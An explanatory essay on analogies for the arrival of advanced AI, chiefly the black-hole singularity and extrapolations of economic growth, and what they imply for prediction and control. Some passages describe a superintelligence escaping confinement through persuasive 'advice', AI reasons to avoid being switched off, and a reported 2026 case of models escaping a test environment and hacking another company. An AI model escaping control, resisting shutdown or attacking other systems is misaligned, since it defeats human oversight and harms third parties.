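# Analogies for the arrival of advanced AI and what they imply for predictability and control

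## What an analogy for advanced AI claims

Writers often explain the arrival of advanced AI by comparing it to something better known. They have likened it to a black hole, a nuclear chain reaction, the Industrial Revolution, the spread of electricity, the atomic bomb, an asteroid on its way to Earth, a landing of aliens and the evolution of the human species. Each comparison brings expectations with it. A person who calls AI the new electricity usually expects a useful technology that takes decades to spread through the economy, while one who compares it to an asteroid expects a catastrophe that humanity might still avert if people act early. The two comparisons differ on whether anyone can predict or control the event and how suddenly it will come.

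Analogies for advanced machines are older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the young English writer Samuel Butler. Butler described "mechanical life" whose earliest forms were the lever, the wedge and the pulley, and explicitly used analogy to trace its descent. He argued that machines were evolving as animals had and would end by enslaving people. Osborne's note *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man* quotes his claim that they were "gaining ground on us every day". Butler later worked the piece into the novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Osborne adds that Darwin was offended.

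### The range of comparisons

*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI in five groups and notes what each brings to policymakers' attention.

| Group | Examples | What a policymaker tends to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | Brain, black box, alien, god or demon, trick | Black box: opacity, loss of human understanding |
| Operation: how AI works | Evolutionary process, agent, "stochastic parrot" | Evolutionary process: novel and unpredictable results |
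| Relation: how people stand toward AI | Tool, animal, slave, humanity's child | Animal: liability, protection from abuse |
| Function: what people use AI for | Judge, weapon, nuclear-style strategic asset, electricity | Strategic asset: rivalry between states, proliferation |
| Impact: side effects and risks | Pollutant, revolutionary technology, cause of global catastrophe | Catastrophe: whether to pause development |

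International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat. Maas points out that these comparisons have very different implications for whether the weapons are lawful.

According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over twelve months. The metaphors grew warmer and more human after ChatGPT appeared, while the competence respondents attributed to AI declined.

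Most of these images describe what AI is like today. Comparing AI to a parrot, for example, doesn't help anyone predict a date or plan for prevention. Fewer comparisons concern the arrival of more advanced AI. Seven prominent ones draw on aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain, unusually large in humans) and nuclear fission. The brain, though, serves mostly as a guide to how AI systems work, from artificial neurons to learning by reward.

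### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that humans can. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

Definitions differ on what "roughly" means. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and ranking it against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by the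 ability to do most economically valuable work.

Such choices move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both estimates are now dated, but the 69-year gap between them appeared within a single survey.

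Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition usually cited is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, repeated in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016): a mind of any kind that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires a system more capable than large organizations of humans. The difference matters for any comparison in which one side overpowers the other, since an AI that beats every individual expert might still lose to a few thousand of them working together. Since September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" more broadly, as a name for all AI.

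Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast. People who expect a fast takeoff usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace.

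### How an argument from analogy works

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A uranium atom and a computer program have little in common as objects, but they can be compared because in both cases one event sets off the next.

An argument from analogy uses a likeness between two cases to reach a further conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: a familiar case S, the source, resembles a less familiar case T, the target, in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something similar. The philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned this way in 1785. The other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and the Earth bears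 life, so he concluded that the other planets may bear life too. True premises do not guarantee the conclusion of such an argument.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, laid such arguments out in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Each row shows where the two cases agree or differ, and each column shows what causes what within one case. John Maynard Keynes had earlier named the kinds of row. Known likenesses form the positive analogy, known differences form the negative analogy, and features of the source that nobody has yet been able to check in the target form the neutral analogy. The inferred feature Q always comes from the neutral rows. Nearly everything of interest about superintelligence is neutral, because it does not exist yet.

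An analogy can be weak even if most of its rows match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one color gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of life on Mars. That support is weaker for Mars today than for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold is bad for life.

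Hesse required that the known similarities include observable ones, that they be causally connected to the inferred feature, and that no essential property or cause in the source be known to be missing from the target. These requirements are too strict to apply to every analogy. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and correctly inferred a thirteenth, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew that the thirteenth property occurred with the other twelve in laboratory electricity, but he knew of no cause connecting them.

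Paul Bartha later kept the sound parts of Hesse's account and loosened the rest. He sets two conditions. First, the source must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection between the shared features and the feature one wants to infer. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, which means that no known difference breaks it. Only a difference that breaks the connection counts as a relevant disanalogy.

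One argument is that AI will take decades to raise productivity because electricity did, and AI resembles electricity in being useful to most industries. This assumes that broad usefulness is connected to delay. Many economists think that technologies this broad need years of complementary investment before the gains appear, and Sarma and colleagues put the lag in American manufacturing at two to four decades. The connection therefore exists for electricity, but it is less clear whether it holds for AI. Software reaches its users almost at once through the cloud, and a sufficiently capable system might help arrange its own adoption. If that happens, the inference fails, however many other similarities there are between AI and electricity. Electric current is also uniform while AI models vary in quality, but this difference has no obvious bearing on the lag.

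An argument that meets both conditions may still establish little. "Plausible" can mean that a conclusion has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves a closer look. Someone who says that AI progress could run away like a chain reaction, and that laboratories should watch for the signs, needs only the second sense. A forecast of when this will happen needs the first, and usually also a model that can be judged by how well it accounts for data. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, found that scholars also draw on nuclear history for cautionary lessons, which does not require the two cases to be identical. People disagree about how much weight such analogies deserve, and Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value because AGI is unprecedented.

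### Prediction, control and timing

Predicting an event can mean saying whether it will happen, when it will happen, or what will follow. It is possible to know one of these without the others. Seismologists, for example, are confident that California will have another large earthquake but cannot say in which year. For AI, the date also depends on the stage being predicted. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

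A broad outcome can be predictable even when its details are not. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members think it is impossible to say precisely what a superintelligence would do after escaping human control, yet expect the result to be incompatible with human life. Similarly, when a drop of ink falls into a glass of water, we can predict that the whole glass will end up tinted, even though nobody can trace each particle's path. Well-tested physics supports the forecast about the ink, but the forecast about superintelligence needs its own support.

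Control also includes both what people can do before the event (prevent, delay or shape it) and what they can do once it has begun. Engineers can drain an unstable slope but cannot stop a landslide halfway down. Members of the same school of thought say superintelligence is similar, because switching one on before solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is irreversible. In their view, people can exert control only before that moment. With climate change, by contrast, countries can cut emissions late as well as early, and the main obstacle is that each bears the cost of its own cuts while all share the benefit. People who compare AI to climate change tend to propose international bodies modeled on the UN's climate panel.

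Elon Musk has often described AI as a further layer on top of the human brain, which would serve a person's wishes as the neocortex serves older drives. This analogy is more reassuring because it implies that people would keep control of advanced AI without special effort. But the neocortex plausibly keeps serving those drives because it cannot live apart from its body, whereas large AI models run in company-owned data centers and need less and less supervision. Modern neuroscience also contradicts the analogy's premise that the brain is built in separate layers with the old ones in charge.

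A change can be rapid without being sudden. Christiano's slow takeoff would transform the economy within a few years, but each step would follow from the one before. A discontinuity is a jump far above the past trend. Its size can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so an advance that would have taken twenty years at the old pace is a twenty-year jump. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformations across science and technology may be a more accurate picture than a single step change with the arrival of AGI. Whether a change looks sudden can also depend on the observer. Capability could climb steadily inside a laboratory for months while outsiders saw nothing, and its release would then look to them like a jump.

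## The black hole: a future that cannot be seen from here

Many people call the arrival of superintelligence "the singularity". In mathematics, the word means a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by rising to infinity, and physicists use it for the center of a black hole. People who apply it to AI usually mean that nobody can predict what will happen after superintelligence arrives.

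### From von Neumann to Vinge

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam did not mention black holes, a term that came into use only in the 1960s.

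Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were "amazingly correct". After 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of history was too purely rational, perhaps because of his work on game theory.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. In January 1983 he wrote in *Omni* magazine that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. The change that followed, he said, would be "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in *Singularity*, Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction). Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already run into this problem. To set a story more than a century ahead,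 he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, replaced the black hole with "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress speeding up. He himself considered the creation of minds smarter than humans essential, because people would then no longer be the source of new ideas.

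Vinge thought people could predict the arrival of the singularity but not what would follow. He was confident that it would happen if it was technically possible, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would merely let someone else get there first. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularize the term in a 2005 book, also forecast what would follow. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a near-merger of humans and computers around 2045.

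### The horizon and the center

A black hole has a boundary, the event horizon, inside which gravity is too strong for light to escape. The horizon of a non-rotating black hole has a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the black hole's mass and c the speed of light. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the radius is about three kilometers.

Nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can come back or send a signal out, because it would have to travel faster than light. Yet a person falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. The stretching force there is weak when the mass is large, and no local measurement can detect the horizon. Its position also depends on what falls in later, so an observer could already be inside one and have no way of finding out.

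A black hole's singularity is at its center, where the equations of general relativity give infinite curvature and "relativity itself founders", as Vanity Fair put it in 1984. Later writers have confused the center with the edge. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, for example, carries a summary in which Vinge's comparison is to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole".

General relativity holds on both sides of the horizon, so a physicist outside can calculate what happens inside, except at the center, even though nobody can report back from there. For a black hole of about four million solar masses, like the one in the middle of the Milky Way, a falling person would reach the center within about a minute of crossing the horizon.

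| Black hole | Counterpart in AI | Did Vinge use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known laws fail at the center | Existing models of society and technology stop working | Yes, with the black hole in 1983 and without it in 1993 |
| No signal escapes the horizon | Nobody can find out beforehand what the world will be like | In substance, as the "opaque wall" |
| Nothing that crosses can return | People cannot regain control or undo the change | In substance: a runaway "beyond any hope of control" |
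| A falling observer notices nothing at the horizon | People pass the decisive point without knowing it | No. He expected a rapid upheaval, though its trigger might surprise even the researchers |

The lack of signals proves little about AI. No signals reach us from any part of the future, yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because they have good laws and good data. The case for an unpredictable future therefore depends on whether our models will fail. In a black hole they fail for a known physical reason that has no counterpart in AI. Vinge thought our models would fail because the new minds would be smarter than we are.

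### Whether smarter means unpredictable

The black hole analogy has a sound argument behind it. If you could predict every move a stronger chess player would make, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, and likewise people could not predict in detail what a superintelligence would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in essays from 2008 that one can often foresee the result anyway. An amateur playing Garry Kasparov does not know which moves Kasparov will make but can be nearly certain of losing. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points. The amateur's uncertainty about Kasparov's moves also doesn't make them random. A machine that picked moves by lottery, weighted by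 the amateur's best guesses about what Kasparov would do, would play far worse than Kasparov does.

Vinge used the same reasoning to argue that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be, in an essay that also describes the future as opaque.

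Yudkowsky's reply depends on several things that are true of chess. We know that Kasparov wants to checkmate his opponent's king. The rules are fixed and define what counts as winning. Past games show how strong he is. The two sides also start with equal forces, whereas a grandmaster who starts without a queen may lose to a decent club player. And chess rewards skill, unlike guessing coin flips, where Kasparov would have no advantage.

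The goal is the hardest of these to carry over to AI. If nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, the chess argument shows only that it will probably get what it wants, and we can infer little from that about what the world will then look like. Some writers answer that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If they are right, we could make a forecast without knowing the goal, but their claim has to be argued for separately.

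Even so, it doesn't follow that an AI smarter than people would be unpredictable in every respect. A dog cannot understand its owner's job but can predict that the owner will come home in the evening. Physical limits such as the speed of light also hold however intelligent an AI becomes. How much people can predict, even in broad terms, depends on how much they know about the AI's aims and constraints.

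### Altman's event horizon

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He was using the property that Vinge had left out. He wrote that life was still "much less weird than it seems like it should be" and that the singularity would happen "bit by bit". Altman nevertheless made forecasts. He expected systems that could find novel insights in 2026, which has since happened in mathematics, and thought robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

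His claim is hard to disprove. If crossing the horizon feels like nothing, an uneventful year is no evidence either way, so the claim needs a more definite meaning before anyone can test it.

*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Researchers can look for that by estimating how much AI research is done by AI systems without human help, and whether progress speeds up as that share grows. If the share rose and progress did not speed up, that would count against Altman's claim. Altman conceded that people using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as a system rewriting its own code. He called the use of such tools a "larval version" of self-improvement.

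On the other reading, the horizon is a point of no return. A long, verified halt to the development of more advanced AI would refute that claim, and a determined but failed attempt at a halt would support it. Without either, the claim rests on arguments such as Vinge's about competition.

Altman's later statements are hard to reconcile with a single boundary. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity", a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. But *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He also said governments would need to limit how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, so that people could still understand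 and predict the future. If governments can still impose such a limit, the world has not yet passed a point of no return.

### How well people have predicted AI

Nobody can yet check forecasts about life after superintelligence, but forecasts about the approach to it are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions on AI and other global risks. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI later achieved.

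| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology does not explain the error. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that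 change slowly.

One-year forecasts of AI have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the 2025 forecasts underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

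Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. The median forecast there in June 2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

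OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, on September 8, 2026. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

The low probabilities were partly justified, because the question asked about official recognition. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so even a proof from 2026 cannot count by the end of 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland gave this reason for putting the chance of recognition by 2027 at only 2%. He put the chance by 2030 at 40%.

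Some of the experts' other reasons were wrong. One wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all". More optimistic forecasters relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. His date was off by about two months, although a rival company solved it first.

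In these errors, people mostly underestimated AI's abilities, which does not look like the effect of an opaque wall, because a wall should make them miss in both directions. Forecasters can correct for a consistent error, but they may be repeating this one now. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

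The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065, so even people who expect AGI this century are very unsure when it will come.

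Experts are also unsure how much AI will change the world. They put the chance that its impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity at 35%, agriculture at 24%, and the rise of humans at 11%. Forecasters' past accuracy offers little help in choosing among such views. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people predicted the next few years and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

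## Farming, industry and the extrapolation of economic growth

Some researchers predict when AI will transform the world by extrapolating from the long record of human population and economic output, rather than by asking experts. Twice in the last 12,000 years, growth has become many times faster, first with farming and then with industry. If advanced AI brings a third speed-up of the same kind, researchers might be able to use the first two to estimate its size and timing. Unlike the black hole analogy, this one is based on measurements, though the oldest are poor.

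### The population curve that ended in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food and then level off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different, because they can communicate and join forces, so that a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. They wrote this as

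dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

where N is the population, t is time, and a and k are constants. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, aN^(1/k), which rises as the population does. In ordinary exponential growth the rate would stay the same. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K = (k/a)^k and t₀ is a date that depends on the starting population. As t gets close to t₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity.

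In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's doublings keep getting shorter, so it can reach infinity by a fixed date. For example, if the first doubling takes 100 years and each one after it takes half as long as the last, the second takes 50 years and the third 25, and an endless series of doublings fits into 200 years.

The best fit had k = 0.990, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and t₀ = 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. It gives 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, close to the actual figure of about 3.0 billion. It gives 96 billion for the start of 2025 and 131 billion for the middle of that year, but the actual population in 2025 was about 8.2 billion.

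The curve also fails in the distant past. It puts the first human, a lone "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out themselves, and their choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they took the pattern seriously but not the exact date. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

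### How falling fertility broke the loop

The date has now passed, and population growth stopped following the curve decades ago. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). By UN estimates, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

The usual explanation for why growth may have sped up is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. Unlike most things an economy needs, any number of people can use the same idea at once. A farmer can copy a neighbor's plow design, for example, and the neighbor can still use it.

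Roodman, an economist then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills would by itself double output, just as a second identical factory would. Better technology doubles it again, to four. Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input rises by four units, from two to six, and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and would grow 49-fold in the third.

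Rising output stopped increasing the population first in the richer countries. Davidson (2021) dates the change to about 1880 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another Open Philanthropy report. From then on, families had fewer children as they grew richer and spent more on educating each one, so extra output raised living standards instead of population. If the loop explains the earlier acceleration, growth should have stopped speeding up soon afterwards, and it did. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since 1900.

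In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, which he attributes to the mass use of fossil fuels. Earlier growth was slower and had a different shape. Population has departed from the hyperbola this century, and he expects it to peak around 2030, when the hyperbola would have reached infinity. If he is right, the 1960 curve described about three centuries well, and its fit to earlier centuries was partly luck.

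### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson describes long-term economic growth as a series of exponential curves, where others see a single accelerating one. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world output into three "growth modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own fixed doubling time. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

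| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Industry's date looks oddly late because Hanson's preferred model treats its arrival as a long, gradual change. In the model, farming displaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labor, while industry and farming helped each other. The world economy was only halfway through the change to industry in 2020, so the observed doubling time, about 15 years, was longer than the model's 6.3 years for industry.

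To estimate the next mode, Hanson assumed it would be faster than industry by one of the past factors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 250, 150 and 140 gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. Hanson concedes that it is hard to see how this could happen, and expects such growth to run into physical limits within a few decades at most. But he points out that a forecast of industrial growth would have sounded just as fantastic to farmers.

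The figure is less precise than it looks. In the mailing-list message *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he describes it as "measured in days, not years". In the blog post *The Great Cycle Rule*, he rounds the past doubling times to a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years. Applying the same division to these rounded figures gives a range of three weeks to nearly three months. All these estimates rest on two or three earlier transitions.

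Hanson's dates for the next mode are weaker still. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. Hanson also tested his models on data up to 1900. A simpler version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. Since then it has overestimated growth. It predicted that the world economy would be growing by between 5% and 6% a year at the halfway point, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year.

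Hanson's account of how a new growth mode begins may be more useful than his numbers. A fast-growing activity starts as a tiny part of the old economy. Most such activities slow down because the size of the surrounding economy limits them, but very rarely one transforms that economy and sets the growth rate for the whole. On this view, a coming transition would be visible in small sectors that are already growing at the new rate.

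### Turning output into researchers

Roodman built a more careful version of the hyperbolic model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He let the growth rate of world output Y depend on Y^B and added random shocks to represent events like plagues and wars. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is above zero, growth tends to speed up, and without the shocks output would reach infinity at a finite date. Fitting the model to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 gave B = 0.55. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

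Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the energy reaching the Earth is limited. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in his simulation shot upward and then collapsed. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either explode or collapse, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion.

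The model's record is mixed. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the next two observations were also higher than expected. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more abrupt than a smooth hyperbola would suggest. Since 1990, growth has been lower than expected. On a smooth curve with his parameter values, the world economy would grow by almost 9% in 2026, about three times its usual rate in recent decades.

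Falling fertility would explain the recent shortfall. Davidson asks what would happen if AI systems could do any job a person can do, at lower cost. Companies could then spend their income on more AI workers, including AI researchers, much as farming societies turned food into people. The loop would run from ideas to output to AI systems and back to ideas. It took thousands of years for world growth to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson calls another tenfold rise, to more than 30% a year, "explosive growth". At that rate the world economy would double in under three years.

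This argument does not depend on the ancient data. Most economic models of the last century predict steady growth because each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to operate it. If machines can operate themselves, that limit goes away, and many of the same models predict explosive growth. This holds even though research is getting harder, because the number of AI researchers would rise faster than the difficulty. But AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge research and starting businesses, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report.

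Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than a third if such AI exists. He considers stagnation plausible too, since without such AI a slower-growing population would supply fewer new researchers. Economists in a survey he cites were far more confident of ordinary growth, and all of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organizers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and told them nothing about what AI might do.

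In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse (2025) apply a similar argument to technology. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort by a factor of 25. The AI figure combines two trends: running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times more efficient each year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times. If AI systems and people did equal amounts of research one year, and these trends held, AI would do about 25 times as much as people the next. They conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

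Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the speed-up to be uneven, with fields that need only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, moving fastest. AI's achievements since they wrote fit that expectation. Particle physics and drug development depend on slow or expensive experiments, and much of the economy is more like drug development than mathematics in this respect.

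### Doubts about the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the early numbers to their sources. Many hyperbolic models rely on population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer compiled in 1993. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also found that the best of the newer archaeological datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but this could have been a single jump with no long acceleration before it.

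Paul Christiano replied that he agreed the data between 1 AD and 1500 are too noisy to use. An error of 50% in the population for 1 AD would remove the apparent speed-up after that date, and the real error could be larger. But he argued that throwing out these numbers also removes some of the best evidence against steady acceleration. Growth kept speeding up for centuries after 1500, where the data are better, and a few fixed growth modes fit that period badly.

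In another reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's work, even though any value above zero leads to the same kind of explosion. He accepted that the data are bad and that growth may have come in bursts, perhaps all of them behind us. But a history of bursts is not necessarily reassuring. Hanson's model, which has no hyperbola, predicts a more drastic change than Roodman's. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* also argues that if growth has jumped before, it is natural to ask whether it could jump again.

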